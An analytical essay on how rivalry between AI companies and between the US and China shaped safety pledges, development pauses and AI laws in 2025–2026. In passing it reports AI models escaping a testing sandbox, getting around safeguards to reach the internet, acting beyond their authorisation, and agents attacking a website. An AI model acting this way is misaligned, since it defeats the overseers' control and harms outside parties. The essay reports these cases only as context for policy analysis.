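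Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem" when it weakened its promise to pause dangerous AI development. If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do, before any had overtaken it during a pause.

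In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three causes:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models come out before they finish.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
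- **Difficulty.** Some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that security able to stop the most capable states' top-priority hacking operations is "currently not possible".

A company without rivals would have had the same trouble with its tests and with keeping out the best foreign spies, but it could have waited until it solved these problems. The tests and security requirements had made the promise hard to keep, and competition helps explain why Anthropic didn't keep it despite the difficulty. A long pause would also have cost the company a lot of revenue, though Anthropic doesn't mention this among its reasons.

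The policy could also make Anthropic more careful, because it commits the company to following its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is a sensible strategy in a stag hunt, and it gives rivals who want Anthropic to be careful a reason to let outsiders check their work. The July 2026 version kept an appendix on competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

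Two leading companies held back in 2026 despite competition. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

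Anthropic had no such incident to respond to, but on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the decision was proactive. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than a hundred other employees were following them. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

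The delay is at least six weeks. If the American lead is three to nine months, six weeks is 15 to 46 percent of it, although Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI first. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage.

These decisions are better evidence than promises, because the companies gave up time. But the delays may have hurt them less than it seems. A company whose agents have just attacked a stranger's website has to worry about lawsuits, investigators and frightened customers, so stopping to fix the problem may also be good business. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days before Amodei's announcement, so it was not short of money, and smaller research projects continued during its delay.

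It also helps if rivals slow down at about the same time. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August 2026 to a yellow flag in a Formula 1 race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The AI companies had no such formal agreement, as he pointed out, so each could start again whenever it liked.

Amodei also announced an experimental rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, its newest model would be unavailable for this research about 12 percent of the time. Amodei calls the rule a small first step towards a speed limit.

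### Who agreed to pace the frontier

Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that 1,224 employees of frontier AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for the ability to slow AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers warned that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. A company can endorse the ability to slow down more easily than it can endorse an actual slowdown.

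Amodei used the same phrase in his September essay and proposed three steps, each requiring wider agreement than the last. First, each company would host independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting evaluators and has since begun working with them.

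Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared losing the lead.

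Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman accepted the step that is least burdensome for a company. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also backed shared standards but said pacing does not mean stopping. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went somewhat further. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, so they want to limit the race without ending it.

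As noted earlier, Amodei would slow down only as much as the democracies' lead over China allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also values AI's benefits and thinks people can build it safely, so he might oppose a halt even if China had no AI industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as also arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

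So the same rival can be a reason both to refuse a halt and to accept a modest slowdown. The size of the American lead is therefore very important, and leaders who dislike regulation have a motive to describe it as small.

### The China argument in Washington

American officials have cited the race most openly when opposing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which says the country is in a race with its adversaries and adds, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." The order created a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds.

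In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation. Its central aim was to maintain and strengthen American dominance in AI, according to *2026全球AI立法大变局* (刘 and 李, 2026), a comparison of AI laws by two Chinese law professors. In the framework, the White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

Technology companies have reasons largely unrelated to China to want one weak national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, complains that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

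The CCIA also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

Neither argument has persuaded Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that three years is a very long time in AI.

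Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating. It passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. The privacy group EPIC says the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). It is hard to say how much of the retreat was due to rivalry, because a company trying to avoid the cost of complying and a government that talks about winning a race both opposed the original law.

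### Laws that passed anyway

Several US states have passed binding AI laws despite arguments about competition with China. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and since January 2026 its civil rights law has covered discrimination by AI in hiring.

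The California and New York laws may have passed partly because they required little that was new. GovAI reports that 11 other companies had followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, which then served as a foundation for these laws and for the European Union's. Lobbyists can't easily claim that having to publish a safety framework will make a company lose to China if the company already publishes one.

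Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding California bill in 2024 after heavy lobbying by the industry. He said the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He didn't give competition with China as his main reason. The laws that passed mostly require disclosure, and none limits how powerful a model may become, so they don't show that a state could pass a costly limit on AGI during a race.

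The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 made stronger federal rules more likely. On 23 July members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, restrict and shut them down. According to 刘 and 李, the government could order a shutdown if an AI killed at least ten people, caused more than $100 million of damage or evaded attempts to stop it. A company that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day.

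The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed to let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

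The pressure behind these proposals was mostly domestic. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Rivalry still limits what Congress can do. The new cross-party House caucus on AI safety wants to curb the dangers without giving up American leadership. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would also have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

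In the meantime the federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it calls for the companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A summer of accidents had given the government a reason to seek an agreement. Trump's fear of losing the lead in AI gave him a reason not to make it binding, but industry lobbying and his general dislike of regulation would have had the same effect.

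### Europe's delay and China's rules

The European Union's AI Act rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission's most specific reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. But it also presented the change as a way to make European business more competitive. Dozens of companies had asked for a two-year delay in an open letter in July 2025.

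The missing standards would have been a problem for the Commission even without foreign competitors, but a government less worried about falling behind might have kept more of the original timetable. The delay has little bearing on AGI, because the Act has a separate set of duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and these have applied since August 2025.

China regulates AI too, although people who argue that American rules would let it win the AI race seldom mention this. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment before launch. Since September 2025, they have also had to label what their AI generates. New rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some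 of their humanlike agents in response.

These rules burden Chinese companies during the same competition that supposedly makes regulation too risky for the United States. The Chinese government accepts the burden because it cares about political control and social stability. But it also made concessions to industry. A draft of April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. Under the final version, issued three months later, they only had to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. The final version also exempted research and any system not offered to the public, so a laboratory could train an AGI for its own use without breaking these rules. The government said it wanted to balance development with security. Competition with the United States and China's weak economy probably both motivated the concessions.

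### Security rules

Rivalry can also produce stronger rules, most obviously against model theft. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of the most powerful models protect them against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety agreement. Companies and states inside the agreement would not need to treat each other as threats, so the security standard is higher when a rival is hostile than when it is trusted. Anthropic has begun to train sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

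The government is tightening its control of chips for the same reason. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Members of both parties then pushed to add new chip rules to the annual defence bill. These included parts of the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia has announced that some foreign cloud companies will have to verify where its chips are.

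Chip tracking is the best current case of rivalry helping AGI regulation. Politicians want to track chips to keep them from China, but an agreement with China would also need chip registers. A government that has already built a register for its own purposes could offer to share some of it.

Security rules do much less to prevent accidents. A well-guarded laboratory can still build an AI it cannot control, and its security measures may keep out the independent evaluators who would notice. Secrecy also makes it harder for a rival to know whether the laboratory is restraining its AI development.

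### Government control over a few projects

A government that saw AGI as vital to its security might take control of the few projects able to build it. It would then have fewer developers to regulate and could order them to stop.

The United States did something similar with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it. The act also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Rivalry clearly contributed, because Congress strengthened the bill's secrecy provisions after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. In the following years, no private company could build a bomb or even a reactor.

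Government control stopped companies from racing, but it put the commission in charge of both building weapons for the arms race and judging whether the race was safe. The commission tested bombs in Nevada and assured people living downwind that they were in no danger, although fallout was reaching their towns. Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because the same agency was both promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

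Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have taken over a frontier AI project. The closest steps are plans for the American government to examine models. In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, according to Siegler. 刘 and 李 report that Obernolte and Trahan's bill would let the commerce secretary stop the use of a model if auditors found an imminent risk of catastrophe. Either plan would give the government more power over AI, but fear of accidents explains both at least as well as fear of China does.

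### Competition to set the world's standards

A government or company may also adopt rules early in the hope that others will copy them. This has happened among companies. Within a few months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Amodei thinks competition for staff helped. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead on safety, so it encourages its competitors to race as well as to copy its safety practices.

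Governments' rules spread across borders too. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. A company that works in both places may find it cheaper to follow the stricter rule everywhere than to run two systems. For its rules to spread this way, a government needs a large market and has to act before others have settled on something weaker.

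There is less evidence that great powers strengthen their rules to beat each other. The closest case involves two allies. In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, and the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week. Both governments wanted to be seen as leaders, and both ended up with government experts who could test frontier models but had no power to block a release. The United States has since renamed its institute twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

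The United States and China also compete for influence over standards, but either could win that competition without strict rules. A country choosing between American and Chinese AI may care more about price, performance and access to chips than about limits on AGI, and it may prefer the supplier that scrutinizes buyers less. Neither government has clearly adopted a stricter limit on AI development to set the standard before the other.
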